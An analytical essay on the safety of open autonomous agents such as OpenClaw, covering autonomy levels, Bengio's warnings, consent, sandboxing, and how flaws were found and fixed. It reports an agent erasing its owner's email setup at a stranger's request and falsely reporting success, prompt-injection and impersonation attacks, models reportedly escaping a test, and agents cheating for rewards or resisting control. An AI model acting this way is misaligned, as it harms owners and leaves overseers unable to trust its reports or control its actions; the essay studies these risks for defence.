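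How serious this is depends on how much of an agent's ability comes from the scaffold. BabyAGI took about three days to build, by Herd's account, and GPT-4 wrote all of its code. If a capable model needs only a crude loop, withholding one achieves very little, because anyone can build one in a few days. One of Herd's readers took this view and argued that if GPT-4 could navigate the real world, AutoGPT would have been enough to show it. Another, who had spent a lot of time trying to get ChatGPT to run long games of Dungeons & Dragons, found that some ways of arranging the prompts and memory worked far better than others. If the second reader is right, a good published scaffold gives careless or malicious people something they could not easily have made.

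If the model is closed, the company that serves it can still cut off access, whatever has happened to the scaffold. An open scaffold running an open-weight model is the hardest combination to recall, because anyone with copies of both can keep running them without permission.

Defenders of openness reply that the same tools help people protect themselves. In a July 2026 letter, more than fifty companies argued that open-weight models can be used to defend against attacks. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that the balance generally favours the attacker. It gives the example of a deadly pathogen. AI could help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

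The example is less persuasive for agents that attack computers. A software patch can reach millions of machines much faster than a vaccine can reach millions of people, and defenders can run the attacking agent against their own systems first. But defenders have to find the flaw, fix it and persuade people to update, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated. Whether defenders benefit overall probably depends on who they are. A bank with a security team can make good use of a published agent, but a parent whose agent watches the school inbox usually won't know there is anything to defend against.

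### Autonomy as the hazard

Mitchell and colleagues are unusual critics because they favour openness. All four work at Hugging Face, whose platform people use to share models and datasets. They object to how much control people hand over to an agent, whether or not its code is public. They divide systems into five levels according to what the model controls. The table below applies these levels to the parent who wants to keep up with school emails.

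| Level | What the model controls | What it might do for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own text | Summarise an email the parent pastes in |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program follows | Sort mail into "school" and "other" |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Search the inbox for the word "museum" |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Search, read, message the parent and check again |
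| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Write a program that fills in the form and returns it |

At the first four levels, a developer decides which functions exist and can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can write a function that nobody planned for. An OpenClaw agent with command-line access and no sandbox fits this description well.

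Mitchell and colleagues examine how rising autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Risks to privacy, safety and security all grow. One reason is that individually harmless steps can combine into something harmful, so approving each kind of action separately does not make the whole plan safe. The effects on efficiency and helpfulness are mixed. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend agents that leave people some control.

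Their evidence is a review of research and product marketing, so it shows how harms could arise but not how often they do. Their conclusion about benefits also goes further than their analysis supports. They acknowledge that an agent can assist in more ways at each higher level. A fixed list of functions would have ruled out the kind of help OpenClaw gave in the Marrakesh episode, when it found its own way to transcribe a voice message. Perhaps they mean that the last step adds too little benefit to justify its risk. That is plausible for a missile system but harder to defend for a personal assistant in a well-built sandbox.

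Mitchell allows for that distinction in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, a May 2025 interview. She considers the risk highest when an agent writes and runs its own code outside a secure environment. Even a sandbox can let in malicious code, because models sometimes write code that calls functions that do not exist. Attackers have begun to create functions with those names, so the agent itself brings in their code.

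She had once assumed that nobody would let a system run untrusted code unsupervised, since any programmer knows how much a short command can destroy. She had herself lost three months of work by deleting the wrong folder. By 2025 she expected people to build and release fully autonomous systems with no human constraints, whatever she recommended. She still wanted the code to be open so that independent auditors could examine it and nobody would have to take a company's word that it was safe.

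Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example shows the value of checks by trained staff who have other sources of information. An owner approving an agent's fortieth command of the day may add very little protection.

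Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, is more worried about agents that become cleverer than people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the danger comes from combining great ability with the pursuit of goals. Nobody knows how to state a goal so precisely that an agent cannot satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. An agent can also behave well in every test despite having learned a different goal from the one intended. And almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on and gains more resources, so even a harmless instruction could lead it to resist control. They add that some people might release a dangerous agent on purpose, for profit or because they want machines to replace humanity.

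They propose building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could also check other agents. Before an agent forwarded a bank statement, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely forwarding it was to cause harm, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high.

This is close to the Plan A that Mowshowitz preferred but thought unworkable, and it has the same weakness. A programmer could write a loop that asks a Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve a goal, takes that action and asks again. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold unethical answers. But anyone who could download the system and run it privately could leave out the second copy. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused, which is why LawZero, the non-profit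 he founded to build such systems, has a board of prominent figures as well as a research programme.

Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid experiments that might have extremely bad outcomes when nobody can say how likely those outcomes are. Mowshowitz could answer that holding back weak agents is also a gamble, because of the overhang, and that the principle does not settle which gamble to avoid. Bengio and colleagues avoid this dilemma only if societies can actually decline to build general agents, and their real disagreement with Mowshowitz is over whether societies can do so.

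By September 2026, Yoshua Bengio was basing his argument on misbehaviour that had already occurred. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces it to the way companies train their models. They first train a model to imitate human writing, much of it by people pursuing goals. They then reward it for solving problems, completing tasks with tools and pleasing human raters. A model trained this way behaves as if it were still seeking rewards, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get them. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to grow more serious as models improve, unless companies change their training methods. He told AFP that AI needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026).

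If he is right about the cause, hobbyists are not the source of the problem, because the tendency to cheat comes from a model's training, while a scaffold gives the model the means to act. Bengio's warning in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* was about agents developed by leading companies. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, and that Anthropic then found its own models had got out too.

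Supporters of open agents can therefore say that a ban on hobby code would leave the work to the companies whose systems had just escaped. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a broader version of this argument in the *Wall Street Journal* that summer, when he called it dangerous to think that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. Meta is competing to build AI, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. It is a good objection to a ban that covers only hobbyists, and a weaker one against Bengio, who wants treaties and democratic safeguards that would also bind the companies.

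### Testing on people who never agreed

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of people the decision would affect are against. They suggest it might be morally better to count everyone's vote. They also note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the means to carry it out. The same is probably true of agents, since someone who thinks they are too dangerous to release has little reason to learn to build one.

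Critics of early release compare AI with medicine. A 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety quotes a *New York Times* essay which pointed out that drug companies must put new medicines through rigorous safety checks before selling them, and argued that powerful AI should not enter billions of lives faster than societies can absorb it. Volunteers in a drug trial hear about the known risks and can leave. Owners of experimental agents have agreed to something roughly similar, at least if they have read the warnings. Goldman (2026) reports that one expert, Shea-Blymyer, advised that average users might want to avoid OpenClaw unless they wish to be "the subject of security research", but also thought that researchers could learn a lot from it.

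Agents can also harm people who never agreed to their use. Mitchell describes an agent that reads its owner's email and posts on social media to increase the owner's following. It could publish a private message from a friend, who may not know the agent exists, along with invented details that sound believable because the rest is true. *Tech Things* quotes a software maintainer who had a similar experience in 2026, when an agent attacked his reputation to try to get its code into his project.

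If Mowshowitz is right that the damage falls almost entirely on people who chose to run OpenClaw, the argument from consent is much weaker. It still has some force, because an owner who has read the warnings can put other people's emails at risk. A more basic objection to the argument is that nobody could get consent from everyone an agent might affect. People who send email don't consent to the recipient's spam filter either, and companies with closed products also learn from failures that affect the public.

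This defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but critics can still ask for independent approval and a limited first test. Researchers testing a medicine don't need a whole country's permission, but they do need an independent committee's approval, and they begin with a small number of volunteers. A programmer who publishes an experimental agent needs nobody's approval and cannot limit how many people run it.

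## The case for open code with restricted deployment

Publishing an agent's code and connecting that agent to an inbox are separate decisions, and some people would restrict only the second. Mitchell comes close to this position, since she wants auditors to be able to read the code and limits on what an agent can do alone. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) makes the case in engineering terms, arguing that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access to the machine. A deployer can break up that combination while the code stays public.

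### The restrictions

Suppose the parent who wants school reminders runs the agent's commands in a sandbox that contains only a folder of school documents. If someone plants an instruction in the newsletter to search the computer for saved passwords, the agent finds none. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands inside the standard sandbox also have no network access, and the software rejects any attempt to run a command outside it. But the sandbox doesn't disconnect accounts the agent reaches through other tools. If the parent has connected the whole inbox and let the agent send email, the agent can still forward a bank statement.

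Narrower permissions deal with that problem. The parent could let the agent read only one mail folder and send messages only to the parent. Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, limits internet access in a similar way. Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) explains that the agent starts with a short list of permitted services and the operator has to approve any others. The list includes GitHub and Telegram, where anyone can open an account, so an attacker probably still has some ways to get data out.

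Human approval matters most for irreversible actions. The agent could fill in the museum form on its own but wait for the parent's approval before sending it. But agents ask for approval too often. In a May 2026 post, OpenClaw's maintainers wrote that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes people switch on "YOLO mode" to get on with their work. The software also has to identify the command it is asking people to approve. A rule against the delete command achieves little if the agent can wrap that command inside another one, so OpenClaw now checks inside the common wrappers.

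Vetting skills is hard because scanners often disagree about which ones are malicious. ClawHub scans each skill and refuses to install a version marked as malicious. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 skills submitted to the directory, using three scanners. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80 per cent were flagged by just one scanner, and only 0.69 per cent by all three. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would let almost every suspect skill through, while blocking any skill that even one flagged would stop many harmless ones. In a single month this spring, the project handled about 460 appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked.

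The last precaution is a trial on an isolated machine. 1Password, which sells a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on a main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer moved it to a separate computer and gave it its own email address and password account, as if it were a new employee. Such a trial lets owners see how the agent behaves before it handles real correspondence, but they won't learn much about how it responds to hostile strangers unless someone poses as one.

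Singapore's government endorsed most of these measures in January 2026 in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. An organisation that follows it limits an agent's tools, data and autonomy in advance, and requires a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also tests the agent, introduces it gradually, monitors it, and trains its users. The deployer is responsible for these steps, whoever wrote the code, so a bank could follow the framework with OpenClaw or with a closed product. Zheng and colleagues report that six cybersecurity authorities, including two American agencies, have also urged organisations to adopt agents carefully.

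### Marginal risk

Whether the code itself should be public depends on how much danger publication adds to what is already available. This is the test of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied to open-weight models in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Name a specific threat, including who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without the release.
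3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much the release adds.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. For instance, a study might show that a model could help someone write a scam email, but not test how much harder the job would be with a closed model or a search engine.

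Publishing a scaffold changes criminals' access to agents much less than ordinary users' access. Suppose that 100 criminals and 100,000 ordinary people would run a certain agent if they could get it, and that 90 of the criminals but only 1,000 of the ordinary people could build something similar themselves. Publication then equips only 10 more criminals. It also gives agents to 99,000 ordinary people who would not otherwise have had one, and each of those agents might obey a hostile email.

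The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A competent attacker can write a crude agent loop alone and gains little from a public one, but a parent who could never have written one faces a risk only because somebody packaged the agent well. Keeping the code secret would prevent that harm, but a sandbox and narrow permissions would prevent much of it while leaving the code open to inspection. This is probably the best argument for restricting deployment but not publication.

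The test can miss danger that builds up over successive releases. Each new agent looks harmless beside the last, because the last one has already raised the baseline. If ten releases each add 10 per cent to the danger, it ends up about 2.6 times as high. The test's result can also change after publication, once people connect the scaffold to a stronger model.

### How companies release in stages

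AI companies use a form of restricted deployment that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. They give a system to a limited group, watch what goes wrong and widen access in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse between releases. People could download the models, so OpenAI could have stopped further releases but could not have taken back the models it had already released. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, so when an update in April 2025 made it excessively flattering, the company was able to withdraw the update within days.

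Iterative deployment and public prototyping both depend on the idea that real use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Mowshowitz could accept much of this reasoning, since he hoped weak agents would fail early and in small ways. But iterative deployment lacks outside inspection. Users cannot read the scaffold, repair it or keep an older version they preferred, and they mostly rely on the company's account of what failed. The company also decides when to move to the next stage, and earns more by moving sooner.

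Public prototyping has no release stages, because the first upload is available to everyone. An open project can partly imitate them. OpenClaw now offers a slower release channel and publishes a scorecard of which features are mature enough for critical work. ClawHub can block further downloads of a bad skill. None of these measures affects a copy that someone has already installed and does not update.

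### What OpenClaw 2.0 protects

The popular open project OpenClaw added restrictions on its own use in version 2.0, released in August. Owners can now give each session one of four levels of access, from read-only to full. The release also ties each approval to the exact command and person involved, so an agent cannot reuse permission for one command to run another. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the installer now refuses any setup that would put the agent on a network without authentication. But TechSpot noted that sandboxing remained off by default.

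The table lists the main protections and their limits. It draws on OpenClaw's official release notes, *v2026.8.1*, and two other documentation pages, *Security trust model* and *Security*.

| Protection | Default | Documented limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | The agent's reach still depends on the tools, folders and network access the owner allows |
| Approval before running commands | Off | Guides a trusted owner but does not isolate hostile users |
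| Access level for each session | Older sessions keep their previous settings | Full access runs without approval prompts |
| Review of what a plugin asks to do | On for outside plugins installed through OpenClaw | Does not show that the code is safe |
| Store for passwords and keys | Covers only what the owner puts in it | Does not encrypt them on disk |
| Labels on text from outside | On | Hostile text can still influence the model |
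| Roles for people who share an agent | Off | Do not isolate people who distrust one another |
| Block on network setup without authentication | On | Ready-made container versions accept outside connections by default |

The maintainers describe their defaults as conservative, which is a fair description of the limits on who can reach the agent. On an ordinary installation, other machines cannot connect to the gateway, and on most chat apps a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. The defaults are much looser about what the agent may do once it accepts an instruction. It runs commands directly on the owner's machine without asking, which the maintainers call a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner.

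This leaves a gap for prompt injection, because the newsletter with the planted line arrives in an inbox the agent already has permission to read. The maintainers tell deployers to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance, but the sandbox that would do this is off by default. They also do not count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox, so an owner without these barriers may suffer an attack that the maintainers regard as expected behaviour.

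Much of the documentation explains what OpenClaw does not treat as a security boundary. The project supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning one owner or a team whose members trust each other. A family could reasonably share a gateway. Everyone who can message an agent shares its powers. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can also read and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other people's conversations. People who do not trust one another, such as a landlord and tenants, therefore need separate gateways, and preferably separate machines.

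Steinberger relied on this model when he criticised *Agents of Chaos*. Writing on OpenClaw's site, he complained that Shapira and colleagues had run the agents with administrator rights, disabled guardrails and no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He has a point about the administrator rights and about opening the agents to twenty outsiders, since the project does not support that arrangement. His complaint about the missing sandbox is weak, because the project's documentation says that agents run without one by default.

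Releases since then have focused on other things. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* led with diagrams inside conversations, easier installation and safer updates, and the October release led with backups and skills. For riskier settings, the project's main answer is a separate platform. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced this open-source system for managing agents in sensitive environments, which had not yet reached version 1.0. Companies with the resources to build their own protections already do so. OpenAI, where Steinberger works, runs such agents with sandboxing, monitoring, automatic review of their actions and separate identities for agents.

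### Whether people keep the defaults

The main objection to restricted deployment is that nobody can enforce it on copied code, since anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The maintainers accept this. They wrote in May that people will keep installing plugins from elsewhere and that the project should not pretend users do not own their machines. They aim to "make the safe path better" so that most people take it.

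Supporters of restrictions can reply that most people never change default settings. Jared Spool, a usability researcher, collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5 per cent had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and users who had left it off assumed that Microsoft had a good reason. OpenClaw's users may be more adventurous, since installing an agent takes some curiosity. But Zheng and colleagues argue that many now lack technical training, and that such people often don't recognise a risk, don't know the remedy or can't carry it out. These users would probably leave a sandbox on if it were on by default.

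People are more likely to turn off settings that interrupt them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that newcomers to Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. This supports the OpenClaw maintainers' worry about approval prompts. People are more likely to leave a sandbox on because it can run unnoticed until the agent needs something outside it.

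There is little evidence about OpenClaw itself. Zheng and colleagues cite the journalist Brian Krebs, who reported in March that hundreds of its control panels were open to the internet. Some of their owners had presumably changed a setting, but others may have installed a container version that was exposed from the start. Nobody seems to have published how many owners use the sandbox, and the project collects detailed usage statistics only from people who agree to send them.

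If people do keep the defaults, the choice of defaults matters a great deal, and the reply counts against OpenClaw. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of 47 attacks in which OpenClaw's standard defences succeeded only 17 per cent of the time on average. The test probably predates version 2.0, but commands still run outside a sandbox by default. Turning the sandbox on for everyone would protect people who never open the settings, but it would make the agent somewhat less useful. For example, a sandbox without network access would have stopped the agent in Marrakesh from getting Steinberger's voice message transcribed.

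Restrictions are easier to enforce inside an organisation, because somebody other than the user controls the machine. Lin writes that most IT departments currently ban agents like OpenClaw. The United Nations University says it has instead built isolated workspaces where staff or students can run OpenClaw, with activity logs and controls on network access. A parent using a home laptop has no such administrator and depends on the settings chosen during installation.

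## Whether public use finds failures early and gets them fixed

The case for early release depends on people finding failures while they are still small and then fixing them. OpenClaw is the best test of this so far, because so many people have run it, attacked it and written down what went wrong. They found hundreds of flaws within months, and the maintainers often fixed the code quickly, but the fixes reached owners' machines more slowly. A small private team might also have found many of the same flaws before anyone's inbox was at risk.

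### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own isolated virtual machine, with email and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break them. The team counted at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail, along with several attacks that failed.

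In the first case, a researcher gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered to reset its email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash then erased its email setup and reported success. Its owner had to reinstall the software by hand and found the original email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

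The agent disabled its owner's mail program at a stranger's request without protecting the secret. Its false report that the job was done may be the more serious fault for anyone hoping to learn from early failures, because an owner who reads such a report has little reason to check. Shapira and colleagues saw agents falsely report success in several cases.

Another agent managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, whose routine emails contained a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. The agent refused when a stranger asked directly for the Social Security number, but when the stranger asked for the full email instead, it sent the whole email, including the number.

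Impersonating Ash's owner took more attempts. One researcher changed their display name to match the owner's, but Ash noticed that the account was different and refused to cooperate. The same trick worked in a new private conversation, where Ash had no earlier messages to compare. Ash deleted its memory and instruction files and accepted new instructions about who was in charge. Several researchers had tried before one of them found this gap, which is some evidence that more testers find more failures.

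The study shows that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often. The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can work out what share of attacks succeeded. The closest thing to a success rate comes from one researcher's attack on one agent, Ash. The researcher planted instructions in a shared document that Ash treated as its rules. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, and the researcher reworded them until it complied.

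Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, notably by letting people other than the owner message the agents. The results are therefore more relevant to families or offices that share an agent, and to anyone whose agent reads email, since strangers can always write to an inbox.

Few of these failures led to a repair in OpenClaw's code. Shapira and colleagues suggest one defence against impersonation, writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, but they note that this is harder on services without such a number. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's site that shared access of this kind is "the design, not a hidden auth bug". The researchers reported it as a failure, but the maintainers considered it a misuse of the product, which they don't patch.

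### What owners report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined what owners and developers had themselves reported. The researchers, from York University in Canada, collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models agreed on 1,218 posts that might describe a security problem, and human readers kept 162 of them. The researchers also checked 358 security-tagged issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page and found that 180 described a concrete weakness.

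One report can describe several weaknesses, and the 342 that remained contained 521.

| Kind of weakness | Number | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | 35.3% | An agent does something its owner never permitted |
| Exposure of private data | 96 | 18.4% | Chats or keys turn up in replies, logs or control panels |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text changes what the agent does |
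| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% | A skill or plugin runs harmful code |
| Passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% | The software stores them where the agent can read them |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Outsiders can reach a private control panel |
| Use of resources | 18 | 3.5% | An agent repeats a task without limit |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | The owner has no record of what the agent did |

Some of these reports come from situations that researchers might not think to create in a laboratory. One owner connected an agent to Discord and Telegram and complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another owner's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for) in six hours. In 2023, Etzioni had considered this the most immediate danger.

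The figures are weak evidence of how common the problems are. Most people who run into trouble never post about it, and a company that suffers a leak may have good reason to keep quiet. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that attackers could exploit each weakness, and they call their counts lower bounds. They checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but with a sample that size, as many as 1.5 per cent of the rejected posts could still be relevant. Out of roughly 24,000 posts, that would be about 360, more than twice the number they kept.

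Of the 180 GitHub issues, 137 were closed and 43 open when the researchers collected them. Some closed issues led to repairs. The maintainers added a screen that shows pending actions after one report that owners could not easily see what they were approving. After another report, they improved the logs, because poor records had made prompt injection hard to detect. But maintainers also close duplicates and requests they don't intend to act on, so the 137 closed issues can't all be counted as repairs. The totals also don't show whether failures were found early, because they don't include how long each weakness had been in the code before anyone noticed it.

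Reddit users also gave one another advice. Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 suggestions from the comments, of which 27 per cent were about limiting what an agent can access and 17 per cent were about isolating it. They take this as a sign that owners are making up for safeguards the software lacks. The advice helps only the owners who read it, because it doesn't change the software.

### One flaw, from discovery to update

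A flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253 could leak the access token for an owner's agent. An owner who visited a malicious web page could lose control of the agent, even if it was not reachable from the internet. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Hijack OpenClaw AI Assistant* reports that an attacker could then switch off the sandbox and the approval prompts, so the restrictions discussed in the last section would not have contained the damage.

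Two security firms found the flaw, which affected every version before 2026.1.29, just as OpenClaw was becoming famous. Branquinho's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (2026) describes how one of them, Ethiack, pointed its automated hacking tool at a running copy early in the afternoon of 26 January. The tool confirmed the flaw an hour and 44 minutes later. Ethiack told OpenClaw's maintainers that evening and, at their request, submitted a fix the next day. The fix entered the main code on the evening of 28 January, about 51 hours after the report. The other firm, depthfirst, had an AI system examine the source code. In *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a depthfirst researcher describes following up the system's finding and combining it with a second flaw.

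The maintainers released the repaired version on 29 January. Ethiack's account, dated the same day, links to working attack code, so owners had little or no time to update before attackers could use it. On 4 February, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) told staff and students to update the software and replace their access tokens, and said there was no confirmed widespread exploitation.

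Many owners had not updated their copies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that a large share of the copies exposed to the internet were running outdated software. HEAL Security put the figure at 78 per cent, using data from SecurityScorecard, a firm that scans the internet for weaknesses. Such scans miss copies on home computers, which were also vulnerable, so nobody knows how many owners had not updated. Later in February, SecurityWeek reported that attackers were still exploiting flaws in old versions.

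The discovery and repair of this serious flaw fit the supporters' case for early release. Outsiders found it around the time users arrived in large numbers, and OpenClaw, then a two-month-old hobby project, fixed it in about two days. The delay came afterwards because each user had to install the fix, whereas a company running a hosted agent could have updated everyone at once. Users also had a reason to wait, since upgrades often broke working setups. The maintainers have since reworked the update process.

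According to the same SecurityWeek article, OpenClaw had no known unfixed catalogued flaws as of version 2026.2.17. Over the twelve days from 17 February, the project's list of security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) grew by another 150. A young project may have no known unfixed flaws only because researchers haven't finished looking.

### Who finds the flaws

Programmers have long argued that if enough people read the code, somebody will spot any bug. The number of OpenClaw advisories seems to support them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* found 602 published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides the first 470 into three waves: 73 by 16 February, 150 in late February, and 247 more by mid-April. The second wave arrived while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the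 first.

Far fewer people found these flaws than the totals might suggest. AISLE, a security firm with an AI system that looks for flaws, counted who received credit for the first 73 advisories. There were 75 credits, because some advisories name more than one finder. AISLE had 15, five other GitHub accounts had 29 between them, and everyone else had 31. Six sources therefore received nearly 60 per cent of the credits. AISLE was advertising its own success, but the advisories are public, so anyone can check the count.

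The people who find flaws in the code are mostly specialists, often using AI tools, not the owners who describe problems on Reddit. Owners notice an unexpected message or bill, but they may see no sign of a leaking access token, so someone has to look for it.

OpenClaw's fame gives specialists a reason to look for its flaws. Steinberger calls every catalogued flaw in the project a "career trophy". An agent with 300 users may have just as much access to those users' email, but finding a flaw in it won't build anyone's reputation. OpenClaw's record is therefore a poor guide to how much free scrutiny the next experimental agent will get.

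Older software shows how long a flaw can survive in public code. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) reported that the company's models had found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for careful security reviews. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those years. Publishing code lets outsiders inspect it without asking permission, but it doesn't ensure that someone competent will.

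### Whether maintainers can keep up

Every security report takes up a maintainer's time, even if it is worthless. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's site that handling a report properly five times a year was annoying, but that "fifteen times a day breaks the process". By the end of April, the maintainers had published 535 of the project's 1,309 reports and closed 746 as invalid. Reports that claimed a critical flaw were the least reliable, and the maintainers published 14 of those 109.

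The project received an average of about twelve reports a day from 10 January to 30 April. If each took an hour to assess, one person would need about twelve hours a day, including weekends, and would spend over half that time on reports the project rejected. Steinberger says the rate has since dropped significantly, but judging by the published counts, another 67 advisories came out in the first half of May, more than four a day.

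The maintainers themselves marked the 746 reports invalid under rules that exclude most prompt injection, so some of the reports may describe real ways an owner could be harmed. An outside group would have to review a sample to estimate how many.

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits, is an attempt to correct this imbalance. Engineers use OpenAI's models to search open-source projects for flaws, then check every security finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. They also write fixes. OpenAI considers the checking essential because its models are good at finding flaws but also produce many false alarms.

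Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the first week covered 19 projects and that the engineers proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers had already accepted 37. The firm concluded that finding bugs is now easier than confirming them, judging how serious they are and writing repairs that maintainers will accept. It advises projects to write down what they count as a security flaw, because AI tools otherwise tend to rate everything as critical. OpenClaw had already done this to help its maintainers reject bad reports.

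Trail of Bits publishes a running tally, and by early November it covered 72 codebases.

| Stage | Issues | Share of all issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Repair accepted by the project | 472 | 23% |
| Repair submitted, not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| No repair written yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Two-thirds of these confirmed issues still had no fix, even though they came from engineers who had offered to help fix them. Part of the backlog may be new, since projects joined at different times, and some teams work fast. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours. But the tally suggests that better reports won't clear the backlog unless more people write and review fixes.

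The queue is also a security problem, because the longer a reported flaw goes unfixed, the more likely an attacker is to find it. Two firms using AI tools independently found CVE-2026-25253 at around the same time, and an attacker with a similar tool could presumably have found it too.

### The Trail of Bits audit

OpenClaw went through the same programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, reports that Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws. None was critical, two were of high severity, 16 were medium and six were low. According to the summary, the project fixed every flaw that needed action, and owners could get the fixes in version 2.0 or in a long-term version for people who prefer fewer changes. Version 2.0 came out about three weeks before the summary, so owners who updated promptly were better protected than in January.

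Many of the flaws concerned permissions that changed or got lost partway through a job. An agent might pass a request through several steps without carrying over the limits on what it could do, or the software might check one resource and then act on another. Sometimes the software used several internal names for the same thing and handled them inconsistently. The auditors also stressed that when an owner withdraws an agent's access, the change has to apply to tasks already running. Agents are especially prone to keeping withdrawn access because they can work for hours on a single instruction.

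The public had produced more than 600 advisories by the middle of May, and the audit still found 24 flaws. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer of another project who said the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had been audited the year before and had received countless AI-generated reports. The firm presumably chose its most flattering quotations, but they are consistent with the OpenClaw result. A skilled team that talks to the maintainers and studies how the project is supposed to work can find flaws that a much larger crowd has missed.

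The absence of critical flaws is harder to interpret. Months of public attacks may have led to fixes for the worst ones, or the auditors may have run out of time, since the programme normally gives a project one engineer for a week.

### Whether private testing would have found the same failures

A private team could have found much of this before release. Shapira and colleagues needed twenty researchers and two weeks, on machines that put nobody's real inbox at risk. Ethiack's tool attacked a running copy from outside and took less than two hours, so it would also have worked on an unreleased version. Trail of Bits worked directly with the maintainers and reported its findings to them privately.

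It is less clear whether anyone *would* have done this testing without publication. In November 2025 OpenClaw was one man's weekend project, and security firms had little reason to audit it for free. Publication made it famous, which attracted the firms and later the sponsors. A large company could have paid for the same work at the start, so the argument that only the public can supply enough testers is much stronger for hobbyists than for companies. Even for hobbyists it is getting weaker, because a programmer can now have an AI tool look for flaws before uploading anything.

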